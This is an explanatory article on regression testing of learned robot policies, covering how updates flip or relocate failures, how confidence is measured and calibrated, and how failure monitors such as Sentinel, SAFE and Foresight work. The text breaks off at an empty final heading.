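# Regression testing of learned robot policies and whether updates remove or relocate failures

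## Learned robot policies and what a regression test means for them

A robot policy is the part of a robot's software that decides how the robot moves from moment to moment. In a learned policy, a neural network makes that decision, and it learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of following hand-written rules for the task. Regression testing is an older practice from ordinary software, in which engineers rerun the tests a program used to pass after every change, to check that what worked before still works. Robot developers need the same check because they retrain their policies often, and each retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The practice only partly carries over to learned policies because of how they learn and how engineers correct them.

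### How engineers train a policy

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four widely used policies to put a green ball into a basket, with two red balls nearby as distractors. Each policy takes two camera images and the positions of a small robot arm's six joints, and predicts a sequence of actions called an action chunk. Each action is a set of target positions for the joints. ACT, a transformer that Cowling trained from scratch, predicts 100 actions at a time. At 30 actions per second, the arm moves for 3.3 seconds before the network processes new camera images.

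An operator recorded 225 demonstrations for this task, about 17 seconds each, by moving a second, matching arm. Training on such recordings is called behaviour cloning. The network takes the images from one recorded moment and predicts an action, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to bring the prediction closer to what the operator did. *HyperVLA* (2025) gives the error in its simplest form, (â − a)², where â is the predicted action and a the demonstrated one. This formula does not measure whether the ball ends up in the basket. Small errors also add up and carry the robot into positions that no demonstration contains, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. *FAR* (2026) makes the same point about the moments after a failure, which expert demonstrations rarely cover.

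In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulated copy attempts the task itself and receives a reward when an attempt goes well. Training makes the rewarded actions more likely.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a network pretrained on large collections of images and text. RT-2, an early example, output robot actions as if they were words. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) traces the development of VLAs from RT-2 to OpenVLA and π0. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), most VLAs learn from demonstrations, first from large mixed collections and then from recordings of the particular robot or task. Some developers then add reinforcement learning. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia judges that VLAs are still well short of human reliability and that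 lighting, object shape or the wording of an instruction can disrupt them.

A world model, unlike a policy, predicts what will happen, or how well a task will go, if the robot carries out given actions. Developers can use one to judge a policy without running the robot, but the world model is also a learned network, so an update can make its predictions worse.

### Rollouts and failure modes

A rollout is one attempt at a task from a given starting state, and it ends in success or failure. The starting state includes where the objects lie, how bright the room is and where the cameras stand. Cowling tested every model on the same ten ball placements, with 30 seconds for each.

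The rule for judging success needs the same care. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over while setting it down. Two of the three people watching scored the trial as a failure, and the third scored it as a success. If one of them had scored the old version of a policy and another had scored the new one, their disagreement would have looked like a change in the policy's performance.

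Failures that occur at the same step of a task and show the same pattern form a failure mode. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a typical one: the robot misses a bowl, then moves its empty gripper to the plate as though it held the bowl. Cowling sorted 877 failures among 1,340 rollouts. The arm never started in 282 of them. The gripper closed without catching the ball in 259, and it had the ball but lost it in 161. The arm knocked the ball away or hit something else in 127. The remaining 48 had various other causes, such as picking up a red ball. An overall success rate counts all of these failures the same way, although they need different fixes.

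### Regression testing in ordinary software

Suppose a calendar program gets 29 February wrong. A programmer finds and corrects the faulty line, then adds a test for that date to a suite that runs after every later change. If the test ever fails, the programmer checks the latest change first. When the suite grows too large to run in full, engineers work out which parts of the program a change can affect and run only the tests for those parts.

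*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to models that classify text, using a fixed "regression set" of examples to compare the old model with the new. The equivalent for a robot is a regression suite, a saved set of cases that developers rerun on every new version. Each case is a task with a starting state. An update is any change to the weights or the training data that produces a new version. The calendar example works because the same input gives the same result, the fault has a location, and the program has separate parts, but all three are much less true of policies.

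**The same policy can pass and fail the same case.** Cowling ran twelve pairs of tests, each pair using one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and the same ten placements. The outcome changed between the two tests on 40 of the 120 placements. Independent draws at each pair's average success rate would have produced about 44 changes, so a single result on a single placement carried little information.

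Results vary between runs partly because nobody can set up a real scene in exactly the same way twice, and partly because many policies sample their actions at random, so identical images can lead to different movements. Results also vary in simulation. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the average success rate fluctuated across ten repetitions of one experiment, even though the simulated scenes were identical. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), a rerun of a published checkpoint with its official seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) missed the posted scores by more than 27% on three tasks. Slight differences in how the simulator renders light and shadow may be the cause.

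Ordinary software has unreliable tests too, but rerunning one usually takes seconds. On a physical robot, a person usually has to reset the scene after every attempt. The site Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots.

A learned policy has no faulty line of code to correct, and Agia notes that the opacity of current policies makes it very hard to find out why one succeeds or fails, which hinders debugging. Engineers therefore make most repairs through training. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) describes one such procedure. An AI agent takes an observed failure and moves the robot and the objects in a simulator to create more scenes with the same failure. Recovery programs then produce examples of how to get out of it, and the policy trains on these together with the original demonstrations.

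Sometimes a failure can be traced to a specific part of the training data. One of Cowling's four policies, Diffusion Policy, never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts. The demonstrations began with an idle stretch, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. When the policy was retrained without that stretch, it failed to start in only 15 of 150 rollouts. ACT and the VLA π0.5 learned from the same uncut recordings and started every time, so the idle stretch caused failures only in combination with a particular policy. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method closer to editing a line of code. It aims to remove one recurring faulty behaviour from a VLA's weights while preserving what supports successful execution, though the edited policy still has to be tested for both.

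**All behaviours share the same weights.** Correcting a calendar program's leap-year code should not affect its printing, but a learned policy has no such separation between behaviours. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, cite a principle that Sculley and colleagues drew from their work at Google, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) explains that because models learn from data, changing a small part and retraining changes the entire model. Engineers can restrict an update to some of the weights. Cowling, for example, froze the vision-language part of π0.5 and trained only the part that generates actions, which holds 16.7% of the weights. But every task on that robot uses the weights that were trained.

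Retraining can change behaviour even when the data stay the same. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four copies of SmolVLA, a compact VLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. The arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten rollouts, depending on the copy. The copies' errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%, so a developer could not have seen the difference in behaviour from that figure alone. It is therefore unsafe to skip any group of regression cases on the grounds that an update was unrelated to them.

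### The four outcomes of an update

When developers run an old and a new version on the same case, there are four possible results: both succeed (success kept), only the new one succeeds (success gained), only the old one succeeds (success lost), or both fail (failure kept). A lost success is also called a negative flip. The term comes from image recognition, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate as the fraction of all cases that are negative flips.

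Here is an invented suite of 100 cases, with one rollout per case for each version:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 65 (success kept) | 15 (success lost) |
| Old version fails | 15 (success gained) | 5 (failure kept) |

Each version fails 20 of 100 cases, a success rate of 80%. Only 5 of these failures are shared, so the new version passes 15 cases that the old one failed and fails 15 that the old one passed. The success rate doesn't show these changes because it measures only the difference between gains and losses. When both versions score 80%, the new one could fail anywhere from 0 to 20 of the cases that the old one passed.

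This pattern is common. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses the same four-way count for robot policies, but it compares one policy with and without a sudden change in the scene, whereas an update test would compare two versions of a policy. For π0.5, the change turned 1,376 successes into failures and 261 failures into successes, out of 8,000 cases. The success rate alone would have shown only the net loss of 1,115.

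Developers also cannot reliably predict which successes an update will undo. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six language model updates and finds that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which correct answers became wrong. Robot policies may behave differently, but the result is a reason to rerun the easy cases along with the hard ones.

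The invented table could look almost the same without any update. If one version with an 80% chance of success on every case ran the suite twice, on average 64 cases would pass both times, 4 would fail both times, and 16 would flip in each direction. Cowling found a similar pattern when comparing π0.5 trained with and without averaging of its weights. Each variant comprised five models, one for each amount of training data, and every model ran once on the same ten placements. The two variants scored 33 and 34 out of 50. In 19 of the 50 paired rollouts only one variant succeeded, 9 one way and 10 the other, which is about what retesting an unchanged model produces. In real suites, the chance of success usually varies more between cases. In a shirt-folding test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies always succeeded from three of the five starting states and mostly failed from another.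 A flip on cases as stable as those is stronger evidence that the policy changed. In general, though, a negative flip reflects only two rollouts, so developers need repeated runs and a significance test to claim that the update lowered the chance of success.

### When a failure has moved

Even a well-established gain on the old failing cases may leave the robot no more useful. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts and the second in 14. In six of its seven failures, the first policy missed the bar or dropped it too soon. The second picked up the bar all 20 times, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar down somewhere else. The second policy was not an update of the first, but if it had been, a developer who checked only the grasp would have reported that the update completely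 fixed the problem.

A relocated failure is one that an update has moved to another step, mode, task, condition or level of confidence. Some relocated failures are new, while others already existed but were hidden by an earlier failure that ended the attempt. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an account of an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, compares failure labels from 2025 and 2026 on the same tasks. The figure for falls dropped from 7.2 to 4.5 and the figure for a stuck robot from 2.8 to zero, while failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking and placing, stayed at around 30. The paper's explanation is that fewer attempts now end early, so more of them reach the difficult handling steps. If that is right, the robot improved even though its most common failure remained about as common as before.

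To show that a failure is gone and has not turned up elsewhere, developers need repeated successes on the case that used to fail. They also need results on the cases that the old version passed, including tasks unrelated to the repair, and on the later steps that the old version seldom reached. Finally, they need to know how confident the new version is when it fails, since an update that leaves fewer failures but predicts a high chance of success in each of them may have made the robot harder to supervise.

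## How the confidence of a robot model is measured

Confidence is any number from a policy, or from a monitor attached to it, that engineers treat as the policy's chance of success. Most policies output only movements, so engineers have to derive this number, usually from the probabilities of action tokens, the disagreement between several predictions, an estimate of task value, or a separate predictor trained on the outcomes of past rollouts.

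### Probabilities of action tokens

OpenVLA, like RT-2, outputs actions as if they were words. It describes each action with seven values, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each value into bins, gives every bin a probability and executes the most probable one. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the seven chosen bins to get a single confidence. The result depends on how the probabilities are combined. If six of them were 0.95 and the seventh 0.60, the average would be 0.90, the lowest 0.60 and the highest 0.95.

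This method needs access to the token probabilities but no extra training and no record of past failures. Its weakness is that training fits these probabilities to the demonstrator's next action, not to the outcome of the task. Zollo and Zemel expect the probabilities to be related to success because a policy tends to be surer of its actions in familiar situations, where it also succeeds more often. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. If the demonstrators opened and closed an empty gripper at random while moving the arm, the policy will be unsure about the gripper at those moments, even though opening or closing it then has no effect on the task.

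### Disagreement in policies without token probabilities

Diffusion and flow-matching policies, such as Diffusion Policy and π0.5, have no such probabilities. They start from random numbers and turn them into an action chunk in several steps. SmolVLA takes ten steps to produce 50 actions of seven values each. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which is how much and in which direction to change all 350 numbers. It never assigns probabilities to a list of possible actions, so there is no highest probability to read.

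In principle, the finished chunk has a probability density, though this is not the probability that the robot will succeed. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that calculating the density means solving a larger equation alongside the flow, which takes too much computation to be practical with so many dimensions.

Engineers can measure a policy's confidence by comparing several predictions for the same camera images. Sampling one policy repeatedly requires no extra training, but a wide spread may only mean that the task has several good solutions, such as passing a cup on the left or the right. Comparing separately trained copies better indicates what the policy has not learned. Römer and colleagues fine-tune one base policy twice on the same data in different orders. They start both copies from the same random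 numbers and add up the squared differences between the velocities they predict, giving more weight to later steps.

On a real robot, this score identified failures with a balanced accuracy of 73%, which is the average of the accuracy on failed rollouts and the accuracy on successful ones. It added 89 milliseconds to each prediction. Using four copies raised the accuracy to 78% and the delay to 251 milliseconds. Adding random noise to one policy's weights, which avoids training a second copy, gave a balanced accuracy of 68%.

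In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) measure how far a single policy's internal representation of the current situation lies from its representations of the training demonstrations. Their method computes a score up to 50 times faster than a two-policy ensemble, but engineers must refit it whenever they retrain the policy. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) and *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) propose other scores for flow-based policies. The former's score detected failures with an accuracy of 0.794 on nine simulated tasks, with an alarm threshold set from 20 rollouts per task.

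All these scores measure disagreement or unfamiliarity, so engineers still have to relate them to success rates. A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and two copies of a policy can predict the same wrong movement because they learned from the same demonstrations.

### Predictions of task success

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward a policy is expected to receive from that point on. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, the value equals the chance of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that this value is also the prediction of success with the lowest average squared error at each moment of a rollout. They train a predictor by moving each estimate towards the one that follows it, and the last estimate towards the actual outcome. Engineers can also use a world model's prediction of task value as a measure of confidence.

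SAFE, a failure detector for VLAs, is a simpler predictor that learns directly from the final outcome. It uses a policy's internal features during a rollout to predict whether the rollout will succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor on outcomes with the value method and matched or improved on SAFE's calibration using action probabilities alone. Token probabilities can therefore help predict success even when their plain average is a poor estimate of it.

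Predictors of this kind predict the right thing, but they need rollouts with known outcomes, including failures. Failures on a physical robot take time to collect and can damage it. The rollouts also come from one version of the policy, so a predictor may become less accurate after an update changes the policy's features or its usual mistakes.

### Calibration

Let C be the confidence and let Y be 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

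P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every value of c. Among all rollouts with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should succeed.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a set of rollouts departs from this condition. Engineers sort the rollouts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the rollouts. Here is an invented set of 100 rollouts:

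| Rollouts | Average confidence | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10. The average confidence over all 100 rollouts is 0.82 and the success rate is 0.76, a difference of 0.06. The ECE is larger because the policy's underconfidence in the last row does not cancel its overconfidence in the others.

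Zollo and Zemel measured ECE for OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, four VLAs that output tokens. They tested each on four suites of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation. Compressed versions of OpenVLA brought the total to 22 combinations of model and suite. They used 500 rollouts for each combination and measured confidence just before the first action. ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. It was highest for OpenVLA on the suite where that model succeeded least often, in 53% of rollouts.

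However, a high success rate did not guarantee good calibration. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of rollouts on one suite but still had an ECE of 0.162. Only 2.8% of rollouts failed, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.028 of that error, and most of it was underconfidence. A policy can therefore have a high ECE without often failing at high confidence.

Zollo and Zemel tried two ways to reduce the error without changing the robot's actions. One was a prompt ensemble, in which a language model rephrases the instruction in 20 ways and the policy's confidence is averaged over the 20 versions. The robot still follows the original instruction. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE by 24% to 40%, depending on the suite, but made little difference for the other three policies.

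Zollo and Zemel's other method extends Platt scaling, which replaces a confidence c with σ(αc + β). The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and engineers choose α and β to fit the outcomes of a set of test rollouts. Zollo and Zemel found that ECE was up to twice as high for some action dimensions as for others, perhaps because demonstrations contain far more gripper commands than wrist rotations. They therefore fitted α and β separately for each dimension before averaging, which lowered ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

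These results come entirely from simulation, with policies fine-tuned on the tasks in the test. The study did not include any flow-matching policies.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

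The invented set above has 76 successes and 24 failures, which make 1,824 success-failure pairs. If every rollout has the average confidence of its row, the success has the higher confidence in 692 pairs and the two tie in 640. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (692 + 320) / 1,824, or about 0.55, so this confidence is only slightly better than chance at separating failures from successes.

A monitor can be well calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures, or the reverse. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts and a monitor outputs 0.9 every time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives failures and successes the same score. If instead every success has a confidence of 0.99 and every failure 0.97, the ranking is perfect, but the policy is badly overconfident whenever it fails. Ordinary Platt scaling with a positive α can correct the overconfidence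 in the second case but cannot improve the discrimination in the first, because it leaves the order of the rollouts unchanged.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, found the same pattern in practice. They compared several confidence scores for π0.5 on three LIBERO suites, with 50 rollouts per suite for fitting and 450 for testing:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the fitting rollouts, used for every case | 0.017 | 0.500 |
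| Linear predictor trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.731 |
| Distance from successful demonstrations (DeepSVDD) | 0.057 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.876 |

The constant score has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four, but it cannot identify failures because it never varies. VLAConf ranks successes above failures far better than the other three, although its ECE is the highest.

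VLAConf works with flow-matching policies because it uses their internal features instead of token probabilities. It first estimates how familiar a situation is. It assigns each moment in a successful demonstration a random list of 64 values, each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the list from the features and the step number. When many similar moments have different lists, the best prediction is the average of those lists, which is close to zero, while the prediction for a rare moment stays large. The prediction's expected squared length is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of similar moments, so a larger value means a less familiar situation. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift.

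VLAConf then combines the scores from the rollout so far and applies Platt scaling, the only stage that needs failed rollouts. With OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, each confidence query took 65 milliseconds, compared with 713 for a prompt ensemble. Huang and colleagues also ran 151 rollouts on a physical robot. ECE averaged 0.104 over three tasks and was highest, at 0.158, for folding a towel, where the robot succeeded in 24 of 48 attempts.

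Good averages can hide a few very confident failures, which a regression suite needs to capture. Negative log-likelihood, another error measure, penalises these heavily: a failure scores about 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95 and 6.9 at 0.999. In one test with changed instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of rollouts and VLAConf had an ECE of only 0.034, but VLAConf's negative log-likelihood rose from 0.15 before the first action to 0.94 during execution. Huang and colleagues suspect that a small number of overconfident failures caused the increase.

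A good AUROC on a mixed suite can also be misleading. Keller and colleagues found that the usual LIBERO evaluation mainly measures how well a score identifies the tasks that the training data covered well. It is a much less useful measure of how well the score identifies which starting states within one task are likely to fail, which regression testing also requires.

Training can also change the policy's own confidence. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) pairs moments from successful and failed rollouts of the same task at similar points in time, then trains OpenVLA to give higher probabilities to its actions in the successful rollout relative to the failed one. Before this training, confidence had an AUROC of 0.449 on 100 test cases, so failures tended to receive slightly higher confidence than successes. Afterwards, the AUROC averaged 0.739 over three training runs, or 0.733 when token probabilities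 were combined by the same rule as before training.

But the success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55%. A linear predictor that left the policy unchanged reached 0.644, and the test was too small to show that CalVLA was better. Godwin did not test calibration. The experiment is still useful for regression testing because it shows that an update can greatly improve the confidence signal without making the robot more successful.

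### When to read confidence

Confidence changes during a rollout as the policy receives new images. Zollo and Zemel used OpenVLA for most of their tests of how calibration changes during a rollout. Its calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or worsened. The difference in confidence between successful and failed rollouts was also usually largest around the middle. Near the end, a policy can have high confidence in its next movement even though an earlier mistake has made success impossible.

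In one simulated rollout, the robot had to put a wine bottle on a rack. Confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the gripper touched the bottle, and the robot later knocked it over. In another rollout of the same task, confidence started below the alarm threshold, then rose and stayed above it, and the robot succeeded. An alarm based only on the first reading would have stopped the successful attempt.

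A rollout's halfway point is hard to use in practice because nobody knows how long the rollout will last until it ends. Godwin instead measured confidence at fixed steps, 130 and 260, but some rollouts had already finished by step 260, so the two readings covered different sets of rollouts.

Confidence measured before the robot's first action has a major advantage for comparing versions of a policy, because both versions can receive exactly the same images and instruction. Once the robot moves, each version goes through its own sequence of situations, so a difference in confidence may come from the scene instead of the model. The early reading cannot reflect a missed grasp, though, so a test suite can also record confidence at a fixed later event, such as just before the gripper closes, and keep the two results separate.

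### The definition of a confidently wrong case

A case is confidently wrong if the model's confidence C was above a threshold t fixed beforehand and the execution failed (Y = 0). To apply this definition, developers must specify which confidence signal to use, when to read it, the value of t and how to judge success.

The number of failures counted as confidently wrong depends heavily on the threshold. In the invented set of 100 rollouts, 8 of the 24 failures are confidently wrong at a threshold of 0.9, 18 at 0.75, and all 24 at 0.5. A confidently wrong rollout doesn't prove that the confidence was mistaken, because even a perfectly calibrated policy should fail about 2 of 40 rollouts at a confidence of 0.95. The invented policy failed 8 of its 40, so it was overconfident across that group, but only repeated rollouts from the same starting state can show whether that state has a low chance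 of success.

Changing the signal can have just as much effect. If a monitor gave all 100 rollouts a confidence of 0.76, their overall success rate, every failure would be confidently wrong at a threshold of 0.75 and none would be at 0.9. When Zollo and Zemel used OpenVLA's highest token probability instead of the average, both ECE and the mean squared error came to 0.251. About 25% of the rollouts failed, so a confidence of almost 1 in every rollout would produce these values. With that signal, practically every failure would be confidently wrong at any ordinary threshold.

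Signals with similar overall accuracy can also select different cases. Godwin compared how CalVLA and three separate predictors ranked the same starting states by risk. The average rank correlations were between 0.17 and 0.32, where 1 means identical order. A test suite built with one signal could therefore omit many of the cases found with another. Part of the difference may come from the policies, because CalVLA's training changed the robot's actions.

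For these reasons, developers need to choose the signal and threshold before they compare two versions. Suppose an update changes no outcomes in the invented set but lowers every confidence of 0.95 to 0.88. At a threshold of 0.9, the number of confidently wrong cases falls from 8 to 0, although the robot still fails in all 8. At a threshold of 0.85, the number stays at 8. A developer who chose the threshold after seeing the results could report that the update removed all of the confidently wrong cases or none of them.

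Some confidence signals depend on the policy's internal features, so they change when an update changes those features. Developers can then choose one procedure in advance. For each version, they refit the signal in the same way, convert it to a probability using rollouts outside the regression suite, and apply the same threshold. They also need to report the total number of failures, because the number of confident failures can fall when only the confidence has changed.

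## Why confident errors are more hazardous than uncertain ones

A robot that makes a mistake with low confidence can often get help before it does any damage. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that scores the rollout as it runs. When the score passes a threshold, the system aborts the attempt or a person takes control. Other robots back up and retry, or switch to a simpler program that moves the arm somewhere safe.

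When a monitor checks the policy's confidence against a threshold, a confident error passes the check, nobody steps in, and the policy moves on to the next step of the task. The same error at low confidence would have ended the attempt. The extra danger therefore comes as much from the safeguard's reliance on confidence as from the error itself. If a robot has no monitor, a confident mistake is no worse than an uncertain one. Safeguards that ignore confidence, such as a limit on the arm's force, protect equally against both.

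### Acting on a false state

In the missed-grasp case from *LIBERO-RECOVER*, the robot continued to the plate with an empty gripper. In another rollout, the robot had to open the top drawer of a cabinet. It never properly engaged the drawer but still made a placing movement near the plate. *LIBERO-RECOVER* attributes both failures to policies that do not reliably check whether an action worked.

The benchmark measures recovery, not confidence, so these two rollouts don't show that the policies were confident, though there are good reasons to expect they were. In one test by Zollo and Zemel, even the least confident group of rollouts still had high confidence with 99% of the rollout complete, and almost none of that group succeeded. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, cite studies in which VLAs failed confidently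 in unfamiliar conditions, sometimes ignoring the instruction and repeating a memorised movement.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) suggests what a confident error might look like inside the network. Its monitor reads features of π0.5 that correspond to states such as holding a lid. When the monitor named the cause of a failure, it mainly confused attempts in which the robot never grasped the lid with those in which it didn't place the lid. The features for holding the lid had briefly become active in attempts where the robot never grasped it.

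The longer a policy continues with a confident error, the harder the result can be to undo. *LIBERO-RECOVER* contains 2,178 simulated failure scenes, sorted by what recovery requires. On one suite, π0 recovered in 56.4% of the scenes where it only had to repeat the action, 41.9% where it had to adjust the action because the object had moved, 24.6% where it first had to restore the object's position, and 8.4% where it had to clear something else out of the way. Policies that cannot recover tend to repeat the failed action, which often makes the scene worse. An early alarm can bring in a person before the policy moves the object.

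### Fewer failures, more of them uncaught

Suppose a policy fails 100 times in 1,000 attempts, and its monitor, which never raises false alarms, catches 80 of those failures. An update cuts the failures to 50, but the policy is confident in 40 of them and the monitor misses those 40.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 attempts | 100 | 50 |
| Failures that the monitor catches | 80 | 10 |
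| Uncaught failures | 20 | 40 |
| Attempts without an alarm | 920 | 990 |
| Share of those attempts that failed | 2.2% | 4.0% |

After the update, uncaught failures double from 20 to 40 per 1,000 runs, although the rise in success rate from 90% to 95% and the drop in alarms from 80 to 10 both look like progress. The rate of uncaught failures is the failure rate times the share of failures that the monitor misses, which is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 for the old version and 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 for the new one. To keep uncaught failures at 20, the monitor would have to catch 30 of the new version's 50 failures.

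Whether the update is worth having depends on how much worse an uncaught failure is than a caught one. If a caught failure takes, say, one minute of an operator's time and an uncaught one takes k minutes, the old version's failures take 80 + 20k minutes in total and the new version's take 10 + 40k. The totals are equal when k = 3.5. The old version is better when k is higher, for example if each uncaught failure takes ten minutes to clean up.

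Fixing failures alone cannot produce this result, because it would leave at most the 20 uncaught failures from the old version. If both versions ran on the same 1,000 cases, at least 20 of the 40 confident failures must be in cases that the old version either passed or failed with an alarm. The update has relocated failures, either to other cases or to a higher level of confidence.

### Effects on training data and operators

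An uncaught failure can also do harm after the attempt. If the robot collects its own training data and the developers keep every attempt without an alarm as a successful example, then in the invented case 2.2% of the old version's examples would be failures, and 4.0% of the new version's. Behaviour cloning would train the next version to imitate these failures, including any confident movement to the plate with an empty gripper. A separate check of the final scene would keep many of them out of the training data.

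Mislabelled rollouts can also weaken the monitor. Many monitors set their alarm threshold from the scores of successful rollouts. With 50 such rollouts and a threshold at the 95th percentile, the threshold is roughly the third-highest score. If three failures with high failure scores are mislabelled as successes, they can raise the threshold so far that similar failures no longer trigger the alarm.

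An operator who supervises several robots also has to learn how likely it is that an attempt has failed when the monitor is silent. With the old version, about 1 in 46 silent attempts had failed, and with the new one about 1 in 25 have. Yet the operator now hears an eighth as many alarms and may well check less often. The monitor studies described below did not measure this effect, because they tested detectors and not the people who respond to them.

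### Sentinel

A policy's confidence can stay high during a failure, so researchers have built monitors that look for other signs. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents one called Sentinel, which runs two checks in parallel.

One of Sentinel's checks tests whether the policy's plans are consistent over time. A diffusion policy predicts a chunk of actions, executes the first few and then predicts again, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. Sentinel samples many chunks at each prediction and measures how far the distribution of the overlapping actions has shifted. The shift is large if the policy plans to pass an obstacle on the left and a moment later plans to pass it on the right. Sentinel adds up these shifts over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which Agia and colleagues set at the 95th percentile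 of totals from successful rollouts.

A policy that steadily carries an empty gripper to a plate may pass this check because its plans are consistent with one another. The other check therefore uses a general vision-language model to assess progress on the task. Given a video of the rollout so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, the model classifies whether the robot is failing. Agia and colleagues designed this check for policies that stall, drift away or confidently put an object in the wrong place.

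In a simulated box-closing task with mostly erratic failures, the consistency check alone detected 99% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of the successes. When the researchers changed the scenes in ways that mainly produced consistent failures, it detected only 44%. Adding the progress check raised this to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by 7%. On a physical robot pushing a chair, the consistency check detected 8 of 10 failures and the progress check detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successes, which is encouraging but based on few failures and a single task.

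The progress check is also slow. GPT-4o, one of the models that Agia and colleagues used, took 14 seconds on average to respond. In the altered box-closing scenes, it detected failures about 21 seconds into the rollout, compared with about 15 seconds for the consistency check. It also needed video, because it raised an alarm in every rollout, including the successful ones, when given only a single image. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

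### What newer monitors catch

The detector in *SAFE* uses a policy's internal features instead of its action probabilities. In π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, the features of failing rollouts from different tasks clustered in the same region of feature space. One rollout's features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot halfway through the task. A network's features can therefore contain signs of a failure even when its action probabilities are a poor indicator of one.

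The detector's two variants reached an AUROC of 0.72 and 0.73 for OpenVLA on simulated tasks they had not been trained on, while scores based on token probabilities ranged from 0.50 to 0.54. For π0-FAST, the variants reached 0.80 and 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for the token-probability scores. The detector also raised alarms in rollouts where OpenVLA and a π0 model missed the grasp and carried on with the placing movement, the empty-gripper error described above. It adds less than a millisecond to each prediction. To train and test it on a physical robot, the researchers collected 30 failures and 30 successes on each of 13 tasks.

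*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the camera images and the action chunk the policy is about to execute, rather than the policy's internal features. From these inputs, a world model predicts an internal representation of what will happen next, and a small network scores the whole sequence of predictions so far. The sequence matters because an object lying on the table is normal before a grasp but a sign of a miss after the arm has lifted.

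On simulated household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps, Foresight had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the next-best monitor. It reached 0.94 and 0.80 on two benchmarks with shorter tasks. These figures somewhat overstate performance, since Zhang and colleagues report each monitor at the alarm setting that gave it the best result. Foresight's lead on the household tasks was smaller in AUROC, which does not depend on that setting (0.76 against 0.72).

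Any failure that such a monitor misses is a confident error by the monitor's score. A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches failures the first one misses.

### Failures that still get through

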